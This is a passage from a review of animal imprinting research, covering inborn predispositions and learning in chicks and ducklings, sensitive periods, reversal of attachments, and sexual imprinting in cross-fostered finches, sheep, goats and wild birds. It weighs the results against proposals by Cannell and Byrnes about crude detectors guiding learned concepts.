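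One result conflicts with the idea that the built-in test is very crude. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed chicks pairs of hens made of moving dots. Female chicks preferred two hens facing each other to two standing back to back, while males had no preference. If this holds up, some chicks hatch sensitive to how animals are positioned relative to one another, even though they cannot tell a hen from a cat by its walk.

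In a real nest, another chick is the object most likely to set off these detectors by mistake. Rosa-Salva and colleagues found that chicks prefer a stuffed chick to a scrambled one about as strongly as they prefer an intact fowl to a scrambled one. They also cite mallard experiments by Lickliter and Gottlieb, in which ducklings with no visual experience had no preference between a stuffed adult and stuffed ducklings, but ducklings that had grown up together preferred the stuffed ducklings.

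Brood-mates therefore compete with the mother, because they also regularly set off the detector and a young bird can learn to prefer them. Contact with them does not always harm the bond with the mother. In other experiments by Lickliter and Gottlieb, moderate contact with live ducklings improved learning about a stuffed female, but prolonged contact did not. A preference for large things should also help a chick to choose its mother over its siblings.

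Chicks' early preferences seem to include inherited variation that natural selection can act on. Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017), in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, tested three breeds with a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. Chicks of all three breeds preferred the intact hen in their first five minutes of visual experience, but the breeds' preferences then diverged. In quail, breeders have changed inborn colour preferences by selecting for them over several generations.

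### Two processes in the brain

Horn's group explained these results with a two-process theory. A predisposition directs the chick's attention towards a suitable class of objects, such as things with heads. A separate learning process then stores the details of the particular object the chick meets.

In 1989, Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested whether the predisposition limits chicks to learning about hen-like things. They let chicks develop the preference for the fowl in the dark, then trained them on the red box at about 50 hours old. The chicks still learned about the box, so the preference had not blocked learning about other things.

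The strongest evidence that the processes are separate comes from damage to the IMM. In 1986, Johnson and Horn found that destroying it prevented chicks from acquiring a preference for an object by exposure, while their preference for the fowl developed as usual. A year later they trained day-old chicks on one of two stuffed hens and then offered them both. Intact chicks preferred the hen they had been trained on, as did chicks with damage to a different part of the forebrain. Chicks without an IMM preferred neither, so although they could still be drawn to hens in general, they could not learn to recognize a particular one.

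Drugs also affect imprinting and the predisposition differently. DSP4, a poison that attacks nerve cells that release noradrenaline, had no effect on the predisposition at a dose that impaired imprinting. Bolhuis, McCabe and Horn found that testosterone injected shortly after hatching strengthened the preferences of chicks trained on the fowl but not those of chicks trained on the box. They suggested that the hormone acts on the predisposition and not on learning.

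Chicks without an IMM still approach the fowl, so the detector must be able to influence behaviour by a route that doesn't depend on the IMM. This fits Cannell's proposal for how a detector could select a learned concept, in which the inborn circuit controls following until a learned one replaces it. It fits Byrnes's imprinting sketch less well, because there the detector only trains a predictor, and a gosling whose predictor never learned would have no reason to approach its mother. Byrnes's restatement of proxy matching fits better than his sketch, because in it both the crude signal and the learned one reach the circuits for innate reactions.

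Chicks readily imprint on a box at a day old, but in the dark-rearing experiments the preference for heads and necks took another day to appear. The head-and-neck detector therefore cannot be what starts imprinting in the laboratory. A plain box has no head, so something broader must start it. Sensitivity to movement is a better candidate because it is present within hours of hatching. The preference for heads may develop sooner in a nest, because seeing a complex pattern speeds it up.

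### Newborn babies

The work on chicks led researchers to look for something similar in humans, and they found that newborn babies prefer to look at simple face-like patterns. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson extended the two-process theory to babies. They called the inborn process that turns a baby towards faces Conspec, after "conspecific", a member of the same species. Through the second process, Conlern, the baby learns about faces once it is attending to them. The crude human face detector that Cannell and Byrnes use as an example belongs to this line of research.

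Newborn babies in experiments have usually seen some real faces already, because no one can rear babies in the dark. Rosa-Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, describe an experiment that avoided this problem by using Japanese macaques with no previous experience of faces. The macaques looked at human and monkey faces for equal lengths of time, and at both for longer than at objects. Their preference for faces, like the chicks', was not specific to their own species.

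The theory remains influential, and evidence for inborn preferences in babies has grown. When Vallortigara and colleagues published their experiment in 2005, the youngest babies known to prefer biological motion were four to six months old and could have learned the preference. In 2008, Simion, Regolin and Bulf reported it in newborns. Conspec's location in the brain is less clear. Johnson has emphasised regions below the cortex, but in 2019 Buiatti and colleagues reported that the newborn cortex also processes face-like patterns. Cannell and Byrnes place learning in the cortex, so this finding makes it harder to assign the detector and the learner to separate parts of the brain.

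Some researchers also suspect that weak predispositions disrupt later social development and contribute to autism. Newborns at high risk of autism differ from others in what they prefer to look at. This would matter here if the weaker preference caused the later difficulties, but both could have the same cause.

### Whether a predisposition trains the learner

The proposals of Cannell and Byrnes need a detector whose output directly guides learning. Most of the evidence so far would look the same if the detector only drew the chick to its mother, and the chick then learned about whatever was nearby.

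There is little evidence that the preference for heads and necks does more than draw chicks toward an object. If seeing a head also strengthened learning, chicks should imprint faster on a stuffed hen than on a box. As of 1991, Bolhuis had found no report of this, and in some experiments birds needed more time with stuffed models to reach the same preference scores.

The case is better for movement, which Howard Hoffman and his colleagues argued trains a duckling as food trained Pavlov's dogs. At first, their ducklings gave distress calls when they saw a stationary object, but not when it moved. After time with the moving object, they were also calm when it stood still. On this account, the object's shape and colour had come to calm them as its movement did.

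Bolhuis objected that birds also imprint on objects that never move, so movement cannot be the only training signal. Bolhuis also argued that if movement were a reward like food, a duckling that repeatedly saw the object standing still should gradually lose its attachment, but experiments did not find this. The second objection is weaker against the idea of a seed detector, because a value that has become tied to the learned shape and colour should survive when the detector stops firing.

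Miura and Matsushima (2016), in *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting*, tested whether movement affects what chicks learn about colour. They showed moving patterns of red or yellow dots to newly hatched chicks and later measured which colour the chicks preferred. When the dots moved like a walking hen, chicks approached them more during training and learned a stronger preference for their colour. Scrambling the dots did not significantly weaken these effects.

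Miura and Matsushima found no significant correlation between how much chicks approached and how much they learned, although there should have been one if the movement had helped only by bringing the chicks closer. In 1974 Bateson and Jaeckel found a real but weak correlation in a different imprinting experiment. Approach alone therefore explains little of the difference in learning between chicks. Attention could still explain it, because a chick that stands still may be watching closely. Van Kampen and De Vos found that chicks learned more about the shape of a red object than about the same shape in yellow, perhaps because they looked at the red one more.

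The experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to ruling out the possibility that an inborn preference works only by drawing chicks towards an object. Each chick spent 16 hours with a moving circle of one colour and was then tested with pairs of colours. During training, the chicks stayed equally close to their circle whatever its colour. Yet those trained on red later preferred it to most of the other colours between red and yellow, while those trained on yellow preferred it to only two of the alternatives. The inborn preference for red had therefore affected what the chicks learned from the same exposure.

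Wang and colleagues account for this with a model in which learning adjusts inborn preferences. Each moment of exposure updates the chick's preference for every colour:

new preference = old preference × (1 + *αw*)

Here *α* is the speed of learning, and *w* is largest for the colour in view and smaller for colours that resemble it less. Red starts out about twice as attractive as yellow. A chick that sees only yellow must first make up this difference, and for a time it should find all the colours from red to yellow about equally attractive. The chicks trained on yellow for a day behaved roughly this way.

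In this model the predisposition is the starting value for learning, not something that draws the chick to an object or trains its later preferences. Further experience outweighs it but never switches it off. The model may be right for colour, but it is harder to reconcile with the preference for heads and necks, which develops even in chicks that have lost the IMM.

Hadden's *A Neural Network Model of Naive Preference and Filial Imprinting* shows how a separate head-and-neck detector could guide learning. The fixed detector switches on an "approach" unit, and the network strengthens the connection to it from whichever learned unit is active at the same time. The learned unit can then trigger approach too, which ties the learned preference to the built-in one. Removing the learned layer leaves the preference for heads intact, as it does in chicks, but this would also happen if the detector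 had never trained that layer.

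## Experiments on what imprinting stores and when it can be revised

A chick's inborn preferences make it likely to approach a hen, but it has to learn to tell its own mother from other hens. Researchers have measured how long this learning takes, what the chick learns, and whether a later object can displace an earlier one.

Most of these experiments use the preference score and some version of the red box and blue cylinder, which rotate and glow from inside. The score is a proportion, which makes chicks easy to compare but doesn't show how far each one ran. A chick that runs 30 metres towards the red box and 10 metres towards the blue cylinder scores 75, and so does a chick that runs 3 metres towards the box and 1 metre towards the cylinder. A chick that never moves scores 50, the same as one that runs equally far towards both.

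### What longer exposure adds

Fifteen minutes of exposure to the box or the cylinder can give a chick a preference that lasts at least two days, and an hour produces about the same preference score. McCabe describes an experiment in which researchers tested whether the two exposure times had different effects that didn't show up in the score. They trained chicks on one object for 15 or 60 minutes while playing a hen's call, which makes visual imprinting more effective. The next day they showed half of the chicks the other object, without the call, and then gave every chick a choice between the two objects.

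Chicks that had not met the other object scored about the same after either length of training. Meeting it reduced the preference for the first object, but less so after the longer training. The extra 45 minutes had therefore changed something that a simple choice test does not detect. A score taken straight after training is weak evidence of how well an attachment will last once a chick meets another object.

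Some of the strengthening happens after the object has gone. In another experiment, chicks each spent two hours with the red box and were later kept in the dark. From the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, researchers let one group rest and prevented the other from sleeping for long by turning their running wheels for one minute every half hour. The groups then swapped treatments for six hours. The chicks that rested first had a mean score of 84.8, while those that rested second scored 56.2 and showed no evidence of imprinting.

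### From one view of a hen to one hen

Early in imprinting, chicks prefer something slightly new. In one experiment, researchers showed chicks a red or a yellow object and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure, the chicks pressed the pedal to see the new colour. After 30 minutes this preference was weaker, and after an hour they chose the familiar colour.

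The Cambridge ethologist Patrick Bateson explained this with a simple model, which McCabe sets out. Three things change steadily as a chick spends time with an object:

- The familiar object becomes more attractive.
- The chick gets better at telling objects apart, so a smaller difference is enough to make something seem slightly new.
- Whatever seems slightly new also becomes more attractive.

The chick prefers the familiar object at first, and then a slightly new one. Eventually it knows the familiar object so well that nothing counts as slightly new any more, and from then on it prefers the familiar object. The model predicts that the more closely an alternative resembles the familiar object, the later the chick will prefer it. Nobody has tested this rigorously, because it is hard to make objects that differ by the right amounts.

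In a nest, the slightly new thing is often the same hen from another angle. A chick that has just become familiar with her side might move round to look at her back, and so collect the views it needs to recognise her from anywhere. A preference for a new colour does not prove that this happens. It also does not explain every case, since some chicks, mostly males, still prefer new patterns after three days of imprinting. (A taste for slight novelty also appears later, in the choice of mates.)

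The chick also has to treat different views as one animal, and seeing them close together in time seems to help. Researchers showed chicks two objects in turn, either for seven seconds each with eight-second gaps or for half an hour at a time, with the same total exposure. Chicks on the fast schedule later took longer to learn that only one of the objects signalled food, perhaps because they had come to treat the two as one. Another experiment found the same effect with two views of a model jungle fowl, but a third, with different objects and conditions, did not.

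This grouping depends on a memory store outside the IMM, the forebrain region that chicks need for imprinting. Without that store, chicks with a working IMM could still remember their object but no longer grouped objects that had appeared close together.

Two views that alternate within seconds usually belong to the same animal, so the rule extends the learned concept from one view of a hen to the whole hen. But the same rule could link the hen to anything that regularly appears beside her. It helps with the pointing problem only because a hen's back and side appear together more reliably than a hen and a passing dog do.

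With enough exposure, chicks can recognise one individual. In Johnson and Horn's experiment, chicks that had spent four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed hen could tell it from another with similar plumage. Both hens had the features that attract inexperienced chicks, so the chicks must have relied on learned details. This is the clearest evidence that the learned concept is more specific than the detector. It also contradicts, at least for following, Lorenz's claim that imprinting attaches a bird to its species and not to an individual.

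### "Same" and "different"

Ducklings may also be able to imprint on a relation between objects. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) showed newly hatched mallards a moving pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. After 25 minutes of watching and half an hour in the dark, the ducklings chose between two new pairs, one matching and one not. For example, a duckling that had seen two green spheres might choose between a pair of blue spheres and a pair with one orange and one violet sphere. The ducklings tended to follow the pair with the relation they had seen before.

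Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, pointed out how fast the ducklings learned. In Wright and Kelly's own experiments, monkeys and pigeons took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the task with an initial set of eight pictures. The monkeys then needed a set of 128 pictures, and the pigeons 256, before they did as well with new pictures as with those from training. The comparison is not quite fair to the monkeys and pigeons, because they had to answer correctly for a reward, whereas the ducklings only had to show a preference.

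Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, objected that a more robust statistical analysis called the conclusion into question. Martinho and Kacelnik defended their analysis, in which 77 of 113 ducklings (68%) preferred the relation they had seen. The University of Oxford's press release on the study, *Bird-brained?*, gave a slightly higher figure of "about three-quarters".

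Even if the preference is real, the ducklings may have learned symmetry or variety rather than "same" or "different", because two matching objects are also more symmetrical and less varied than two that differ. To test whether variety alone could matter, Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, trained ducklings on cubes with either one colour or several, then gave them a choice between a new cube of each kind. In the first test, ten of the 12 ducklings trained on several colours moved more towards the multicoloured cube. The 12 trained on single colours did not differ significantly from 12 with no training, and the multicolour group's preference had disappeared by the fifth test. The researchers suggest that the ducklings were imprinting again on the test cubes.

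Imprinting on variety would explain some of the earlier result without any concept of sameness. The "same" group is harder to explain this way, because single-coloured cubes had only a weak effect. A later study, *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, tested whether ducklings imprint on the length of the silence between sounds and found only a weak bias towards the familiar length.

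If the 2016 result holds up, it weakens Turner's doubt that crude detectors can tie values to anything abstract, because the ducklings would have become attached to something that no simple test for size or movement can pick out. But they could still see both objects, so what they learned is much less abstract than a concept such as being cheated.

### When the sensitive period opens and closes

Byrnes's sketch puts the imprinting window at 13 to 16 hours after hatching. That figure is often quoted from Hess's work on mallards, where it was the age at which imprinting was strongest, not the whole sensitive period. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues, also citing Hess, put the peak at 13 to 40 hours. For chicks, *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* gives a usual time of 24 to 48 hours, extended by a few days if nothing suitable appears.

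Aoki, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, tested how the ability to imprint develops with age. They put chicks of different ages on a running disc in front of a screen and showed them a yellow object that stood still, then moved and made sounds. Chicks trained at 12 or 18 hours old approached it mainly while it moved. Those trained at 24 hours also approached it when it was still, but they ran towards a blue version just as readily, so they had learned to approach something broader than the object they had seen. Chicks did not clearly prefer the yellow object they had trained on until 30 hours. Each chick was trained at only one age, so the experiment does not show whether a single chick's concept narrows over those hours.

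The researchers kept other chicks in the dark until the fourth day. These chicks ran towards the object less, even when it moved, and as a group they did not learn to prefer it, though several individuals did. Spalding's hooded chicks, which fled from him at nearly four days old, may have been an extreme case of the same change. The loss of interest in moving things resembles Byrnes's training signal switching off, but the learner may have changed too.

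Thyroid hormone strongly influences when a chick can imprint. An enzyme in the brain's blood vessels converts circulating thyroid hormone into a more active form, T3. McCabe reports that T3 in the brain peaks around hatching and rises again when a chick imprints. Drugs that block the enzyme also block imprinting. Chicks four to six days old normally cannot imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can about 30 minutes after an injection of T3. Injecting T3 directly into the IMM also works, so the hormone can act on the region that learns.

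T3 cannot keep the period open indefinitely. McCabe puts the limit at about ten days after hatching, so something else must also help close it.

Imprinting may itself end the sensitive period, because an imprinted chick avoids new objects and so gets little chance to learn about them. If so, the period has no fixed end and should continue in a chick that has found nothing to imprint on. A drug experiment fits this idea. Researchers gave newly hatched chicks a substance that blocks NMDA receptors, which the IMM needs for imprinting. Eight days after hatching, these chicks could still imprint on a model fowl, but untreated chicks could not.

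But learning cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the chicks that Aoki and colleagues kept in the dark could no longer imprint by day four, even though they had not imprinted on any visible object. McCabe also reports that imprinting on one object makes it easier to imprint on a second, as an early dose of T3 does. An imprinted chick may therefore still be able to learn even when it behaves as if the sensitive period has ended.

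### Whether a later object can displace the first

By 2017, experimenters had been reversing imprinting for half a century. Lorenz had called it totally irreversible, however, and that year Wright and Kelly still described it as well established that imprinting "is never forgotten and lasts a lifetime".

In 1968 Salzen and Meyer let chicks imprint on a green or a blue ball and then gave them the other one. The chicks strongly preferred the first ball initially, but came to prefer the second after a long time with it. In later work, the preference for the first object returned when chicks spent three days alone after their time with the second. To test whether chicks had forgotten both objects and fallen back on an inborn preference, Bolhuis and Bateson trained chicks on two objects in both orders in 1990. The preference for the first object eventually returned, whichever object that was.

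Exposure to a second object seems to add a new attachment and weaken the old one without erasing it. In an experiment that McCabe describes, chicks spent two hours with one object, and some then spent three more hours with another. The extra training reduced their preference for the first object even when the alternative was an unfamiliar object, and reduced it further when the alternative was the second object. If a particular computer model of imprinting is correct, the two reductions imply that connections for the new object strengthen by an estimated 4.3 times as much as those for the old one weaken.

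Living with other chicks can have a similar effect. After nine hours with other chicks, those that had imprinted on a box or cylinder showed a weaker preference for the object, and cells in their left IMM responded to it less.

How easily a chick's attachment can be replaced depends partly on its inborn preferences. Two studies in the 1980s found that chicks that first met a live hen did not switch to a later object. A hen moves, calls and keeps chicks warm, so it is hard to tell which of these protects the attachment. The inborn preference can also work against an attachment, as in the box-trained chicks that became more attracted to the stuffed fowl.

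*Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues, 2021) followed this competition over six days. Each chick lived alone between two screens that showed a blue cube, a green hourglass or a pink cylinder moving back and forth. Chicks have an inborn preference for blue over green. The table gives the share of time chicks spent near their first object when they had a choice.

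| Before the choice | The choice | First object blue | First object green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day with the first object | First object or the other colour | 62% | 65% on the first test day, 52% on the third |
| Three days with the first object | First object or the other colour | 69% for both groups together | 69% for both groups together |
| One day with the first object, two with pink | First object or the other colour | 83% | 42% |
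| One day with the first object, two with pink | First object or pink | 37% for both groups together | 37% for both groups together |

After one day of exposure, chicks imprinted on blue kept their preference, but those imprinted on green gradually lost theirs. After three days, both preferences were stable, though chicks imprinted on green still varied more. Ten of 16 significantly preferred green, while 14 of the 16 imprinted on blue significantly preferred blue.

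Both early training and an inborn preference for blue affected the choices of the chicks that spent two days with the pink cylinder. Those trained on green spent 42% of their time near green and 58% near blue, although blue was new to them. Those trained on blue spent 83% of their time near blue. A single day of early training thus made a difference of 25 percentage points, even after two days with another object. The green group no longer preferred green, because the inborn preference for blue outweighed the effect of training.

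When choosing directly between their first object and pink, the chicks favoured pink on average. But 18 of the 31 had no significant preference, ten preferred pink and three preferred their first object. Pink also had an advantage because it was shown more recently and for twice as long. Most of the chicks seem to have become attached to both. Lemaire and colleagues used objects that differed in shape as well as colour, so the cube's shape may explain some of its advantage.

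### Two of the predictions

The proposals of Cannell and Byrnes predict that the learned concept will replace the detector. The experiment with two stuffed hens provides some support, because it shows that a chick can follow a learned individual when the detector does not favour it. The ten chicks that still preferred green to blue after three days' exposure also support the prediction. But replacement seems incomplete in the first week. The detector can still change which object a chick prefers after short training, and it can draw a chick away from a box it has learned to prefer. In the study of sounds, ducklings approached duck calls even when this meant rejecting the timing they had imprinted on.

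These results look more like a sum of learned and inborn attractions, in which the learned part grows with exposure. Cannell could reply that a week is too short for the detector to lose its influence. A better test would be to destroy the detector in chicks that had already imprinted and see whether the attachment survived, but researchers would first have to find the detector. Byrnes's sketch places it in the optic tectum, but McCabe reports that a marker of brain activity there did not differ between chicks that preferred an intact fowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled one.

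The evidence fits the prediction that updating stops less well. Chicks can imprint on a second object after they have begun to avoid it, and even on a third. Further exposure to an object they have already imprinted on also lets them recognise it as an individual and makes the attachment harder to weaken. McCabe adds that they can update what they have learned when an object changes gradually. This favours Cannell's account, in which recognition keeps improving, over a predictor that stops updating after three hours. Byrnes could lengthen his window to several days, but he would still have to explain how a chick imprints on a new object after the window has closed.

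Imprinting may look permanent partly because of the chick's own behaviour. In the reversal experiments, researchers left chicks with the new object for hours or days. A chick that was free to leave would probably return to the old object and miss the experience that could change its preference.

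## Cross-fostering experiments and sexual imprinting

A chick uses what it learns about its mother almost immediately, because it is already following her while it learns. Sexual imprinting is a harder case because the learning happens before the drive that will depend on the learned concept has matured. A young zebra finch learns what to court while its parents are still feeding it, but it does not start courting until it is about two months old, when its parents may be gone.

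The finch also needs a different kind of concept. A chick has to recognise one particular hen, whereas a male finch should court unfamiliar females that resemble his mother, but not his mother herself. He should also ignore males, even though his father fed him too. He therefore has to learn what a suitable mate looks like from birds he should not court.

Researchers study sexual imprinting by cross-fostering eggs or newborn animals, so that another species raises them. If the young later court their foster parents' species, they must have learned this preference, because they could not have inherited it.

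### Zebra finches with Bengalese parents

The best-known experiments used two small finch species that breed readily in cages and will raise each other's young. In *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior*, the ethologist Klaus Immelmann describes tests on 85 cross-fostered birds. Of these, 68 were zebra finches with Bengalese foster parents, and the other 17 were Bengalese finches that zebra finches had reared. He isolated the young birds once they could live independently. After they matured, he gave each male 12 half-hour choices between a female of his own species and one of the foster species. He used different females each time, and never one from the male's foster family.

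All the males preferred the foster species, and many courted only that species, even though its females mostly tried to avoid them and females of their own species usually responded eagerly. If males learned to court whichever females responded, they should have preferred their own species.

Immelmann also kept four zebra finches with one female of each species from the time they left their Bengalese foster parents. They began courting between 61 and 67 days old, and from the start they courted only the Bengalese female. Their preference therefore existed before courtship or mating could have rewarded it.

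Immelmann then tried to change the preference in males that had already shown it in the choice tests. Nine lived with 15 to 50 zebra finches for 3 to 34 months without seeing or hearing a Bengalese finch. Another 14 each lived with a single zebra finch female, and most eventually paired with her. Some of these pairs raised as many as nine broods over almost four years. When he tested the males again, they still preferred Bengalese females.

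Younger birds were easier to influence. None of the seven males that joined other zebra finches before they were 40 days old developed the usual rigid preference for Bengalese finches, although four still showed some preference for them. The seven that joined at 40 days or later all preferred Bengalese females as strongly as males that had never lived with their own species.

To find out when the learning starts, Immelmann left some zebra finches with their own parents at first and later moved them to Bengalese finch foster parents. Those moved before day 15 courted only Bengalese finches, and those moved after day 20 courted only zebra finches. The second group still spent time with their foster parents before day 40, but that time had no visible effect. Zebra finches may therefore learn more readily from their own species, and Immelmann thought they had some unlearned preference for it.

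The prediction that updating stops fits these results much better than it fits the experiments on chicks. The results also raise the question of why the young birds learn from their foster parents rather than from other birds. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* reports that young zebra finches imprint on Bengalese foster parents even when siblings and adults of their own species are present. Immelmann concluded that sexual imprinting requires an exceptionally strong emotional attachment, the kind that parental care creates. If so, the seed detector might respond to being fed rather than to a bird's appearance.

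### A second step at first courtship

Two research groups, one of them Immelmann's, reported in 1991 that cross-fostered males' preference for Bengalese finches could change. They isolated the males at 40 days old and housed them as adults with a zebra finch female for several months. Some of the males switched to preferring zebra finches. But males that first spent two 20-minute sessions with a female of each species often kept their preference for Bengalese finches through those months.

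This probably explains Immelmann's earlier results. Before he tried to change their preference, his males had each been through six hours of choice tests in which they courted Bengalese females. The tests may have fixed the preference they were meant to measure. It is harder to explain in this way why none of the seven males that joined zebra finches at 40 days or later switched, since they had taken no choice tests. Some may have left the aviary before they were old enough to court, as stays in that experiment ranged from 7 to 122 days.

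In *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, Bischof and Clayton tested whether the order of a male's first encounters affects his sexual preference. They isolated young males from day 40 to day 100, then housed each with a female of one species for a week. After three days alone, each male spent a week with a female of the other species. The males then chose between unfamiliar females of both species, and were scored by the share of their song they directed at the zebra finch.

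| Raised by | First female | Second female | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 1.00 |
| Zebra finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.96 |
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.15 |
| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 0.48 |

The mean of 0.48 is misleading, because only two of the ten males had no clear preference. Four preferred zebra finches and four preferred Bengalese finches. A week with a zebra finch could redirect a cross-fostered male's preference, but only if she was the first female he met. A week with a Bengalese finch did not redirect the preference of males raised by their own species, which is further evidence of a bias towards zebra finches.

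Bischof and Clayton watched 11 more males to see why some switched and others did not. Among brothers, the one that begged for and got more food from his Bengalese foster parents later preferred their species more strongly. Males that sang more to the zebra finch in the first week preferred zebra finches more in the final tests. The singing may have changed their preferences, but a male that already found zebra finches attractive would also have sung to them more.

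They propose that imprinting has two stages. In the nest, the male learns what his parents look like. His first courtship then fixes his preference for that appearance if it leads him to a suitable partner. If it doesn't, a preference for the new female can partly replace it.

Oetting, Proeve and Bischof (1995), in *Sexual imprinting as a two-stage process*, found that fixing the preference does not require a check of this kind. They gave isolated males a nestbox for 24 hours the day before the males first met a zebra finch female. These males later preferred Bengalese finches exclusively, although the nestbox gave them no information about females of either species. Among males that had no nestbox, those that were more aroused when they met the zebra finch female were influenced more by her. Arousal may therefore fix whatever preference the bird has at the time, while an arousing first encounter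 also gives it a chance to learn something new.

If the two-stage account is right, the finch forms its concept in the nest, but the concept becomes tied to the sexual drive only weeks later. Neither Cannell's proposal nor Byrnes's sketch of imprinting includes such a delay. The finches also bear on the objection that the predictor in Byrnes's sketch would become less accurate after it stopped learning. Something the males had learned by day 40 still guided their choices after 60 days without seeing another bird, though isolation may have helped preserve it by giving them little new to learn about birds.

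Females seem to settle on a preference more slowly. In *Sexual Imprinting in Female Zebra Finches*, Oetting and Bischof tested 31 females raised by Bengalese finches, measuring how long each spent near and facing a male of either species. Females that had met only a Bengalese male as adults preferred Bengalese males, with a median score of 0.29 on a scale where 1 means exclusive interest in zebra finches. Those that had spent an hour with a male of each species had no clear preference, whichever they had met first. A later week with another male did not significantly change any group's preference.

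After four months alone, most of the females that had met both species had shifted their preference towards Bengalese males, though the change was statistically significant in only one of the two groups. After they met another male, most shifted back towards zebra finches, even when the new male was a Bengalese finch. As in the chicks that returned to their first object after three days alone, later experience seems to have added a new preference without erasing the old one.

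The preference may also last for a physical reason. In *ZENK expression in a restricted forebrain area correlates negatively with preference*, Huchzermeyer, Husemann and colleagues attribute sexual imprinting to an irreversible loss of dendritic spines (the small outgrowths on which nerve cells receive signals) in two areas of the forebrain.

### Sheep, goats and wild birds

Sexual imprinting also occurs in mammals. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues exchanged newborn sheep and goats (*Mothers determine sexual preferences*, 1998). According to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*, goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids. As adults, the males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and three years among their own species did not change this. The females' preference for the foster species was weaker and reversible. In both sexes, seeing the face was important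 for attraction.

*Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the cross-fostered animals, which lived in mixed groups, played and groomed like their foster species but climbed, browsed, called and fought like their own. After the animals moved to flocks of their own species, the females took one or two years to develop an exclusive mating preference for it and kept some social interest in the foster species.

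The researchers also castrated some males within two days of birth. After a short course of testosterone, these males had the same mating preference as intact ones. A male can therefore learn whom to court with very little exposure to his own testosterone after birth, and the hormone can bring out the preference later. This is good evidence that the concept of a mate can form well before the sex drive is active.

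Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *Mate choice and imprinting in birds studied by cross-fostering in the wild*, moved eggs between nests in Norwegian woodland. Great tit chicks grew up with blue tit foster parents, blue tit chicks with great tits or coal tits, and pied flycatcher chicks with blue tits or great tits. The table shows how many of the birds that returned to breed found a mate.

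| Species | Cross-fostered birds that paired | Controls that paired |
|---|---|---|
| Great tit | 27% of 11 | 95% of 20 |
| Blue tit | 100% of 17 | 100% of 11 |
| Pied flycatcher | 95% of 19 | 95% of 39 |

The cross-fostered great tits did not do badly in general, since about 12% of the chicks returned the following year, compared with 13% of the controls. They had trouble specifically with pairing, as one would expect if they courted blue tits that rejected them. The 27% figure comes from only 11 birds, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

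Pairing is a poor measure of what a bird prefers, because a bird that prefers the wrong species may still pair with its own if a suitable partner is persistent. The blue tits may therefore have imprinted on their foster parents despite their perfect record of pairing with their own species. The evidence that flycatchers did not imprint goes beyond pairing. Slagsvold and Wiebe (2011), in *Social learning in birds and its role in shaping a foraging niche*, write that flycatchers did not imprint on their foster parents and that their mate choice seems to have a strong genetic basis. Male flycatchers added parts of tit songs to their own, so they did learn from the birds that raised them, but apparently not which species to court.

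Inborn preferences may be especially important where a young bird has no example to learn from. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* reports that in most duck species of temperate regions, males are absent while the young grow up. A female duckling raised by a foster mother of another species therefore cannot imprint on that species' males.

### What exchanging parents cannot separate

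Cross-fostering separates the effects of rearing from those of inheritance, but it does not show which part of rearing matters, because it changes many things at once. Foster parents look and sound different, may feed the young differently, and sometimes have young of their own. Better-fed brothers imprinted more strongly, which suggests that feeding matters. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary feeding while keeping everything else the same.

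In *Machine learning reveals cryptic dialects that explain mate choice in a songbird*, researchers moved zebra finch eggs within and between four populations, so that birds inherited their looks from their genetic parents but learned their song culture from their foster parents. This design can distinguish a preference for familiar looks from one for familiar songs, since the two go together when a bird grows up with its own parents.

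The exchange is also often incomplete. Oetting and Bischof transferred whole clutches, so most of their young zebra finches had siblings of their own species in the nest. Any learning from these siblings would have weakened the apparent effect of the foster parents or contributed to what looks like an inborn bias.

A choice between two species does not show exactly what the bird has learned. A male that prefers Bengalese finches may have a concept of that species, or he may prefer any small finch without an orange beak. Some of Immelmann's males preferred females in the colour of their foster parents when the alternative was a female of the same species in another colour, so plumage colour alone can determine a preference. Bischof and Clayton found that a male's preference between two females he knew closely matched his preference between strangers (a correlation of 0.90), so what the males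 had learned applied to more than the individual birds they had met.

### Quail that prefer their cousins

Within a species, birds do not always prefer the mates that most resemble those they grew up with. Bateson (1982), in *Preferences for cousins in Japanese quail*, raised quail with their siblings and found that both sexes later preferred a first cousin of the opposite sex. Bateson (2017), in *Avoiding Inbreeding and Incest*, adds that they preferred cousins to both siblings and unrelated birds.

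McCabe describes a similar preference for slightly unfamiliar mates in domestic chickens. Birds that lost the IMM shortly after hatching do not show this preference, so the region that chicks need for filial imprinting also seems to be necessary for a mate preference that appears months later.

Bateson suggests that this preference could arise from two simple processes. Imprinting makes birds that resemble the familiar ones attractive, while habituation, the loss of response to something seen repeatedly, makes the familiar birds themselves less exciting. If habituation spreads less widely to similar birds than imprinting does, the most attractive bird will be slightly unfamiliar. For example, let *d* be how different a bird looks from the familiar ones, in arbitrary units, and suppose

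attraction = e^(−*d*²/8) − 0.5 × e^(−*d*²/2)

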